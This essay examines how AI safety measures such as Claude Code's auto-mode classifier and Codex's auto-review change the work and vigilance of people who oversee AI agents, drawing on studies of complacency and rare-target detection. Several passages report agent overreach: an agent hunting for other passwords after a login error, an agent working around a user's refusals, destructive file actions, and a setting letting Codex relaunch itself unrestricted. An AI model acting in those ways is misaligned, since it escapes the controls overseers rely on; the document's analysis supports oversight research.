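# How technical safety measures change the work and incentives of people who oversee AI

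## What overseers do and where technical safety measures enter

Overseers of AI are people who monitor, approve, rate or audit an AI system's behaviour and can intervene when it goes wrong. For example, a radiologist checks an AI tool's reading of a brain scan, a programmer approves or refuses a coding agent's commands before they run, and a forum moderator rules on posts that a filter has held back. Technical safety measures are changes that developers make to the system itself, such as retraining a model so that it makes fewer dangerous mistakes, or adding software around it that blocks some of the mistakes it still makes. Developers count on the measures and the overseers together to give more protection than either would alone.

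Oversight and technical safety measures also affect each other. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues call oversight "inherently interdependent with other risk mitigation measures" in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar in Germany. Suppose a forum installs a filter that deletes nine in ten dangerous posts. The moderator who reviews the remaining posts will see fewer dangerous ones, which will probably be odder, and will go long stretches without seeing any.

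*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, someone has to be given the job, and a colleague who happens to notice an error does not count. Effectiveness depends on how likely and how severe harm is, so people who monitor attentively but prevent no harm are not providing effective oversight.

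### Four roles

The most familiar overseer at the moment is the user who approves an agent's actions. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, running commands and editing files. In its manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requires the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agent users have to oversee the system while pursuing a goal of their own.

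A reviewer of flagged cases sees only what a person or an automated system has picked out. When an automated system sends a case to a person for a decision, this is called escalation. Moderators on the discussion site Reddit work through a queue of flagged cases. *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, a 2025 study of how they use it, found that moderators can reach filtered posts only through the queue, so they discover false alarms (harmless posts that the filter has caught) there. Moderators who trust the filter completely may skip the queue, and then nobody checks the filter.

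Raters score or compare a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model on their judgements. Ratings affect the next version of the model, so they don't protect anyone from the output being rated. Developers can also use ordinary users' approvals as a training signal, so some people do this work without knowing it. Mitchell and colleagues worry that if a tired user's quick approval counts as evidence of success, training may come to favour plans that are easy to skim rather than plans that are correct. They present this as a possible feedback loop and do not claim to have observed it.

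An auditor reads the records afterwards. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses that front-line colleagues made with an AI tool. Auditors find harm too late to prevent it, but they can get the system changed before it happens again. They can also catch problems that an approver has no time to find, for instance by comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw log of what it did.

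One person may hold several of these roles. A radiologist who uses an AI tool, overrides it for one patient and reports a pattern of errors to the developers acts as user, overseer and informant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a more common division, with the human "in the loop" (approving each decision), "on the loop" (watching and stepping in on exceptions) or "over the loop" (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance). Approvers are in the loop, reviewers of flagged cases are roughly on the loop, and auditors come closest to being over it. Raters have no obvious place in that scheme, which is one reason to prefer the list of four used here.

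### What an overseer needs

When is a person in one of these roles any use? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, answer with four conditions that are necessary and, together, sufficient:

- *Causal power*: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work gives only the appearance of this.
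- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would avert it.
- *Self-control*: the person can choose an action and carry it through, which includes keeping their attention on the task.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests.

In plainer words, an overseer needs access to evidence, power to intervene, competence and motivation. This list doesn't exactly match the formal one, because Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their definition. They argue that a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. That seems right philosophically, but in practice competence should be listed separately because it can disappear while the other conditions still hold, as when an engineer has every log on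 the screen but can no longer read them.

Attention is hard to classify as either competence or motivation. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The oversight then fails even if that person is skilled and sincerely wants to prevent accidents.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. The cue has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A warning in a log that nobody opens is available but goes unnoticed. Even an overseer with formal authority to intervene may find the action too slow, costly or disruptive to take in every doubtful case.

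Motivation is the condition that designers can influence least. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, but concedes that design may not stop a person with conflicting interests. Sterz and colleagues describe such a conflict in hiring. A manager has to invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the AI's ranking, but can correct it only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper.

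### Where technical measures touch the work

Technical safety measures reach the overseer by different routes, and the differences matter more for the overseer's job than the engineering inside them does.

Training makes the model itself fail less often. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists influence on model training among the company's layers of protection. In an invented example, an agent meets a login error and starts searching the user's files for other passwords, so the developer trains the next version to stop and ask. Fewer of the prompts the user sees are now dangerous, which changes the user's job, but the prompts look the same as before and the user isn't told about the change.

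Classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "allow" and "block", can decide in a person's place whether an AI agent may take an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes that mode's classifier as a substitute for a human approver. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer route by itself or asks the user directly for approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Whether the classifier is an improvement depends on the person it replaces. In Anthropic's own test, it let through about one in six of 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions. The company acknowledged that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every action carefully.

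Monitors filter what a person sees and leave the decision to that person. Sterz and colleagues mention a hiring tool that sets aside the AI's clearly fair evaluations of applicants, so the overseer has far fewer to examine and more time for each. However, if the tool misclassifies an unfair evaluation as fair, no person will see it.

Assistants help a person judge cases they would have seen anyway. In content moderation, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a language model can highlight the policy clauses that bear on a post, which saves the moderator from searching a long rulebook. A trial in advertising shows how hard it is to measure the value of such help. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements with the findings of AI judges beside them. One judge flagged 91% of the scenes in which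 any reviewer marked the product as wrong, but it also flagged 70% of all scenes, so random flagging at the same rate would have covered 70% of the marked ones. Some of the agreement may also come from reviewers following the flags they were shown.

Real systems combine these approaches. Auto mode lets a classifier decide at first, then returns decisions to the user after repeated blocks. The moderation pipeline automates the easy cases and sends the hard ones to people, along with reasons.

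### The arithmetic and its hidden assumption

A short formula shows what is at stake. Let p be the rate of harmful cases reaching the person, as a share of all cases, and let h be the person's catch rate, the share of those harmful cases that the person stops. Each harmful case has a chance of 1 − h of getting past, so the residual failure rate, the share of all cases that are harmful and pass every check, is

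p(1 − h).

Suppose 1% of the actions an agent attempts are harmful and the overseer stops half of those, so 0.5% of all attempted actions do harm. The developer then retrains the model and cuts the share of attempted actions that are harmful from 1% to 0.2%.

| | p | h | Residual failure rate | Harmful actions per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the measure | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 500 |
| After, overseer unchanged | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% | 100 |
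| After, overseer less careful | 0.2% | 10% | 0.18% | 180 |

In the middle row, harm falls to a fifth of its original level, in proportion to p. In the bottom row, the overseer has grown used to a well-behaved agent and catches one harmful action in ten. The measure still reduces harm from 500 to 180, but a fifth of the expected improvement is lost. This loss is a behavioural offset. It can be larger with other numbers. If the catch rate was high to begin with and p falls only a little, the measure can even increase harm.

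An 80% reduction in harmful actions means an 80% reduction in harm only if h, the overseer's catch rate, stays fixed. That is natural to assume, because the developer can measure p in a laboratory with no human present, while h depends on overseers whose workplaces the developer may never visit. But h can rise or fall. An overseer with fewer cases may give each one more time; if h rose to 70% in the example, only 60 harmful actions per 100,000 would get through. The catch rate can also change while the overseer behaves exactly as before, since training may remove the obvious failures first and leave the subtle ones.

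The formula weights all harms equally, so a deleted scratch file counts as much as a deleted customer database. It omits false alarms and the errors that overseers introduce by overruling a system that was right. When a monitor selects the cases for review, the harmful ones it fails to flag add to p(1 − h). For raters and auditors, the formula describes only how many errors they miss. The benefit of the errors they catch comes later, when the system is changed.

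Some direct evidence shows that h changes. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, at one point in each session, replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. At p = 1%, that raises the residual failure rate from 0.83% to 0.95% with no change in the agent. The figures come from Anthropic's explanation of why it was replacing manual approval, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. The experiment also did not vary p, so it shows that catch rates fall as prompts accumulate, but not whether they fall as danger becomes rarer. Still, a catch rate that drops by two thirds within one session is hard to treat as a constant. This leaves open when the assumption of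 a fixed catch rate is false and how much that matters.

This worry predates AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial process control and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable try to automate the operator away, but still leave behind the tasks they could not automate. These are chiefly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Skill at running a plant by hand fades without use, yet a takeover tends to come when something unusual is wrong and the operator needs more skill than average. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She added that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. In the terms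 used above, a low p lowers h. She reasoned from earlier studies and from plants she knew, and did not measure how far anyone's catch rate fell. Watching a control-room dial is also very different from reviewing an agent's log, though Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents with little change. Her last irony is the most relevant to safety measures that succeed, because she argued that the automated systems that work best, and so rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

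## How a safety measure rearranges the overseer's tasks

Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the remaining tasks to people. With AI agents, automation also creates new tasks. Once a classifier checks an agent's commands, somebody has to set what it allows, deal with the actions it blocks and inspect work that nobody watched. Permission prompts in Claude Code are the best-documented case, though most of the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and published many of them to justify a new default.

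### Users had already stopped approving every command

By default, Claude Code originally required users to approve every file change and every shell command, a typed instruction that can run a program or move or delete files. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, acknowledges that users couldn't start a large task and walk away under this default. Users accepted 93% of the prompts by one of Anthropic's counts and 97% by another from August 2026. Most commands are harmless, so these high acceptance rates alone don't show that users were careless.

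The number of users who set up allow-rules to stop the prompts is better evidence that people had tired of being asked. An allow-rule is a standing instruction to run any command that fits a pattern without asking. A rule can be as narrow as a single code formatter, but one that covers everything beginning with "python" is very broad, because an agent can write a Python script to do almost anything. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had made an allow-rule for the shell by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules with much the same effect. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users, which would mean nearly half had in effect given up shell prompts, or only of those with a rule, which would mean about a quarter had.

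Other users switched the checks off. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions started in "bypass permissions" mode, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff who use its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file let Codex launch another copy of itself with the restrictions off.

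Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, started building a prototype to review pending actions in his place. It sent each action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person over Slack. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) includes this example. Anthropic chose and published the paper's customer accounts, so they show what some satisfied customers do rather than what is typical.

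A classifier's value depends on the person it replaces, and it replaces no one in sessions that would otherwise have started in bypass mode.

### What auto mode takes over

Anthropic first offered auto mode as an optional research preview. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen a different default. Enterprise customers still had to opt in. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps, on the same three plans. Its published test results cover only Claude Code, so they are weak evidence of how the change will work for users of the other apps.

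Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits later through version control (software that records each change and can reverse it). Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier unless a narrow allow-rule covers them.

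Auto mode suspends the broad allow-rules because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. The rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who leaves auto mode to check delicate work by hand may find that Python commands still run without a prompt because of a rule they wrote months ago and forgot.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. Repeated blocks return control to the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process ends instead, because there is nobody to ask.

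Codex works similarly but starts with a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can act without approval. When the agent requests an action outside the sandbox, a second AI agent approves or denies it in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes this as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions. The system interrupts the agent after three consecutive denials, or after ten denials in the last fifty reviews.

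### Which cases are left for people

Trębacz and colleagues give what they describe as an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven denied cases, and the other three reached a person.

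The number of requests a person had to decide on fell from 720 to three, and the kind of decision changed too. The reviewer considered about 1% of the original requests too dangerous to allow, and all three that still reached a person came from that 1%. If the reviewer is usually right, almost all the requests a user sees are now doubtful rather than harmless, which gives the user good reason to read them.

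Safety training has the opposite effect, since the user still gets a prompt for each command and even fewer of the prompts are dangerous. So of two measures that prevent the same amount of harm, one can leave the overseer with a long, dull queue and the other with a short, difficult one.

When an automated reviewer approves a dangerous action by mistake, the user gets no prompt. Anthropic examined its classifier's misses and found that in most of them the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's recorded history. The user is the best person to catch such a mistake, since only they know what they meant, but under auto mode they have to find it afterwards in the finished work or the logs.

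### The new job

The overseer's first task is to set policy. Auto mode's classifier follows more than twenty default rules about what to block, and users can add rules, make exceptions, and define which systems it should trust. By default it trusts only the code repository in which the agent is working, so a user whose team stores data on a company server has to name that server, or the classifier may treat an ordinary upload as a leak. If users name too many systems, the classifier may miss a real leak. In Vorwerck's account, engineers at Nuro forbade the most dangerous deletion commands outright, and some teams at the healthcare company Garner Health learned to make the classifier more or less permissive.

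People may not be good at writing policies for an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. When participants could set a standing rule, they mostly chose "ask", which put the decision off until the agent was running and so brought back the approval prompts. Most of the overreach that got through did so because a person explicitly approved it at that point.

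Handling blocks requires the user to work out what a refusal should cover. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a programmer who had refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. The researchers want tools to distinguish between refusing one action ("you may not read my password file") and ruling out a whole approach ("do nothing that needs my password"). Auto mode tries to address this by instructing the agent not to work around a block. Codex gives a similar instruction, and also lets the user approve one denied action for a single retry, which the automated reviewer can still refuse. Gusto, a business software company, counted at least one block in about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026.

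Reviewing finished work probably takes up more of the user's time than either of these. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests (proposed code changes) to review. A reviewer can reject bad code the next morning but can't take back a password that an agent sent to a stranger overnight. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the reports that showed whether the damage could be repaired, 40% described a loss that was at least partly permanent. In about one in ten of the reports that recorded when the user noticed the damage, the user noticed only later. People post about disasters more than about uneventful use, so these shares don't describe ordinary use, but they do show the kinds of harm that a final review can come too late to prevent.

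Zhong and colleagues' file system holds an agent's changes in a waiting area until the user accepts them. In eight of eleven test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage themselves. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes before they took effect, but only after spotting them. The user's final review can therefore prevent damage to files, but more depends on how well the user does it.

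Some users now supervise several agents at once. Zhou usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. Each time, he has to recall what that agent was doing and why. An agent may also split its work among subagents, and one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said it was impossible to see what the subagents were doing or what instructions they were following.

Some users still approve actions one at a time. A Gusto engineer switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. Zhou does the same when Claude Code reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Both keep manual checks where a mistake would be serious or would affect other people, which seems a sensible use of limited attention, but it depends on the user recognising in advance which sessions are dangerous.

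### Do people review plans better than commands?

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and it takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more often. If so, moving users' decisions from single commands to plans and results would give them a job that suits them better.

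The two percentages can't establish that, because they measure how often people reject something, not how often they are right to. Suppose 3% of commands deserve refusal and 80% of plans need changes. A perfect reviewer would reject only 3% of commands, while a reviewer who rejects 39% of plans would miss more than half of the faulty ones, even if every rejection is justified. Nobody has published the rates of dangerous commands and faulty plans in these sessions, so we can't tell which of the two people review more accurately.

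Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a command, because a user may turn down a safe plan when they prefer another design or think of something better. A plan that looks safe may still lead to a dangerous command, because the agent writes it before meeting any obstacles. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands gives direct evidence that people miss many of them, but there is no matching experiment with planted flaws in plans.

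There are still reasons to expect people to be more useful at the planning stage. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using an AI model to list the decisions in each and judge who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A user who has thought about the goal of a task can compare a plan with that goal, but may not have considered a particular step before seeing the long shell command for it. This argument supports testing plan review but doesn't replace the test.

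### What experienced users do

Experienced users of an agent seem to rely less on approving each command. Six months before auto mode became the default, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found in the company's usage data that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that users move from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when necessary.

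That fits the data, but so do less flattering explanations. Manual approval was the default, so some of the growth in automatic approval may only reflect people finding the setting. Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, and there are more chances to interrupt a longer turn. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the start from those who gave up after ten. The figures also don't show how many interruptions prevented harm and how many only corrected a matter of taste. The news site The Decoder concluded from the same numbers that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are fair, since the interruption rate almost doubles but nine turns in ten still go uninterrupted.

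In an independent study, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Among the 107 who answered the questions on permissions and oversight, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, 52% check the result at the end, 51% set limits in advance, and 40% let the agent run with little active monitoring. The percentages add up to more than 100 because people combine these approaches. The interviews suggest that practitioners watch more closely when the work is important or risky and less closely once an agent has proved reliable.

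In the same survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and people tend to overrate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers may well be lower.

The interviews also show that permission prompts told people what the agent was doing, a benefit that approval rates don't capture. One interviewee understood individual permission messages easily but was no longer sure what the agent was doing after bypassing them. Another found it hard to understand what an agent had done when only the final result was visible. Removing a tedious check can therefore remove knowledge that the user needs for the final review. Many users seem to want that knowledge in another form, since 58% asked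 for lasting records of the agent's activity. However, 42% said they sometimes skip the agent's displayed reasoning or stop reading it early for lack of time or energy, so a longer log may go unread.

### Which of the new tasks are worth doing?

Work design is a branch of psychology that studies how a job's content and organisation affect the people who do it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* applies a work design model called SMART to oversight. The name stands for five qualities of good work: stimulation, mastery, some autonomy, connection with other people and tolerable demands.

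In one study, psychologists and computer scientists were asked to check how an AI system had graded students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for undeserved points where they knew the AI was weak, and about making sure that borderline answers were graded fairly. They wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution and some exchange with other overseers.

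By these standards, approving commands one at a time is a poor job to have. It is repetitive, and overseers have little chance to master it because the prompt often does not show what matters. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the user sees a routine command to build a program, while a malicious component inside the project reads the user's private login key. The user could not learn to detect this by practicing on more prompts.

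Setting policy looks more rewarding, since it draws on what users know about their own systems and leaves the choices to them. But users get no feedback on a rule that is too loose until something goes wrong, so they may write rules for years without getting better at it. Judging a blocked action resembles the borderline grading that participants liked, provided that users get enough context to decide and aren't just interrupted about a session they had stopped thinking about.

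Final review could be satisfying or tedious. Deciding whether a colleague-sized piece of work is good enough takes skill and is often satisfying, but reviewing three pull requests from each of four agents every morning would be much closer to 82 answers in 20 minutes. Expertise may even add to the load. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, each instruction led to about twelve actions and 3,200 words of output in expert sessions, compared with five actions and 600 words in novice ones. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that following an agent's reasoning too closely turned a person who should be benefiting from AI into a "maintainer of AI". Companies are already automating part of this work. OpenAI reports that an AI reviewer checks every pull request inside the company, which may spare people the dull part or may rearrange their tasks in the same way one step later.

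Overseers may keep some approval tasks for reasons that have little to do with the classifier's accuracy. For example, Garner Health's platform engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people because he doesn't like Claude to act for him when he is communicating with someone.

However, satisfying work isn't always effective oversight. Some workshop participants also enjoyed concentrating on the tests that were easy to grade, but the AI's worst mistakes are unlikely to be there.

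## Why people check less carefully when failures become rare

A good safety measure makes failures rarer in most of the tasks that overseers still do. Psychologists began studying how people handle rare failures long before AI agents existed, and they have found at least four reasons why people check less carefully. People often call all of these "complacency", but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

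### Four mechanisms

*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked, as when a programmer who has watched an agent finish forty tasks without trouble answers email during the next one. *Automation bias* is accepting an automated recommendation instead of examining the evidence oneself, as when the programmer sees that the tests passed and never opens the code. Attention also declines during a long watch, even if the system has a poor record. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when there is no automation to rely on, which is called the *prevalence effect*.

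| Mechanism | What triggers it | What would tell it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | A steady record, while other work competes for attention | People catch more failures when they have nothing else to do, or when the system's reliability keeps changing |
| Automation bias | A recommendation or verdict from the system | People miss errors that they would catch in the same cases without the recommendation |
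| Decline of attention | Time spent watching without a break | People catch less as the session goes on, though failures stay equally common, and recover after a rest |
| Prevalence effect | A low share of harmful cases | People miss more of the same harmful cases when these are mixed with more harmless ones, and they raise fewer false alarms too |

Real cases are hard to sort by cause. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but by then they had been working longer and had seen more harmless prompts, and either could explain the drop. A low catch rate on its own is even weaker evidence of a cause. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. To attribute this to automation bias, we would need to know what share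 of errors they catch in messages that a colleague drafted.

The mechanisms may also share a cause. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central part. Separating the mechanisms is still useful, because a designer can change the length of a shift much more easily than an agent's failure rate.

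### Steady automation

The first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance came from a flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions on a personal computer. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to notice the malfunctions that the routine missed.

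For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

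So people could see the failures, but they missed them when they also had to fly the aircraft, presumably because they focused on the tasks they had to do themselves. An agent's user is in a similar position, since they have their own work to do while it runs. A reviewer whose whole job is to watch for failures may be less prone to complacency, but the sessions lasted only half an hour, so we can't tell how that person would do over a full shift.

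In this experiment, people seem to have monitored the system less carefully because its reliability was steady. Parasuraman and his co-authors compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and some of the constant routines were consistently unreliable, so the results don't prove that people monitor a system less the more reliable it is. Safety training could well make an agent both more reliable and steadier, and the user would then lose the occasional bad spell that kept them watching.

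Experience offers little protection. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

### Rare targets

The prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, occurs even without automation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The more often they answered "nothing there", the faster they gave that answer. Wolfe and his co-authors proposed that people were giving up before they had looked long enough to find a target.

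Checking less carefully because failures are rare differs from losing attention during a long watch. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains, the older vigilance experiments used brief signals, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. In screening tasks, the image stays until the viewer moves on. A permission prompt also stays on screen until the user responds.

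Other researchers have replicated the effect but disagree about what it means. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), 20 young adults searched for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. The ten who could not correct their answers missed 10% of the tools when tools appeared in 50% of images, 19% when they appeared in 10%, and 31% when they appeared in 2%. The other ten could press a key to correct their previous answer, and they missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. This convincingly explains many of the misses, but the groups were small and misses still rose from 4% to 10% among people who could correct themselves, so I would not conclude that corrections eliminate the effect.

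They also doubted it would matter in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and doesn't fall into a rhythm of rapid keypresses. In a 2003 laboratory study of radiologists, Gur and colleagues had found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found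 by at least one.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and her co-authors argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would make the result more striking. But a false alarm in the clinic sends a healthy woman for more tests, while one in the laboratory has no such consequence, so readers may have been more willing to report suspicions in the laboratory. Their false alarm rate was higher there, 27% against 20%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Despite this ambiguity, the study is probably the best evidence that the effect can occur among experts doing their real job.

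The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, however, used millions of searches from a phone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. Game players have less at stake than radiologists, but the game included items so rare that testing them in a laboratory would take far too long, and some failures that worry AI developers may be just as rare.

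*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that when targets are rare, both hits and false alarms typically fall, which suggests that people stop searching sooner and also demand stronger evidence before they report a target. For moving displays, however, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early stopping as the explanation.

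Giving overseers more time per case should help if they miss failures because they stop looking too soon. It may not help if they have started to demand more evidence before judging a command harmful, because a user can then read a harmful command in full and still decide that it is probably fine after seeing three hundred harmless ones.

### Programmers checking an agent's code

The closest experiment with an AI agent, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), analysed the work of only 36 people who could program in Python, most of them at an intermediate level. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a defect that made an automated check fail, and one with a defect that the check did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic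 functionality. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done.

In one task, the function had to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this hidden defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so asking how sure they were would have been a poor way to find the bad code.

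Participants relied on the automated check alone in only six of these 43 failures. In 23, they ran a generic check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, they tested for a plausible but irrelevant problem, and in another five they produced output that exposed the defect but misread it. In the last four, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

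That looks more like a mix of automation bias and lack of skill than inattention. Many participants took a passed check to mean the whole function was correct, or didn't know what else to test. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Participants who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came directly after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, and that a single success may be enough to undo this.

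They call the evidence suggestive, which is about right. The 11 tasks came from only six people. The hidden defects also differed greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed one of them 8% of the time and another 75%, although the difference in timing remained after an adjustment for difficulty. Participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before a visible failure. If the extra care had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, yet it fell to 9%. Perhaps a correct task after a failure makes people less careful than they were to begin with, but with only six people, chance seems at least as likely an explanation. Across all the hidden defects that followed a visible failure, participants fixed 40%, almost the same as before one.

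The experiment can't show what happens over months of use. Each participant did six short tasks, and the agent's code was defective in four of them, so failures were never rare. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more carefully if the work mattered. Someone who has used an agent for six months may be far more complacent than these participants, or may have learned where it tends to fail.

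### Are people just saving effort sensibly?

Perhaps none of this is a failing, and people check less because checking is worth less. Let p again be the share of cases that are harmful, g the increase in the catch rate from reading carefully instead of skimming, L the loss from a harmful case that gets through, and c the cost of reading one case carefully. Careful reading is worthwhile when

p × g × L > c.

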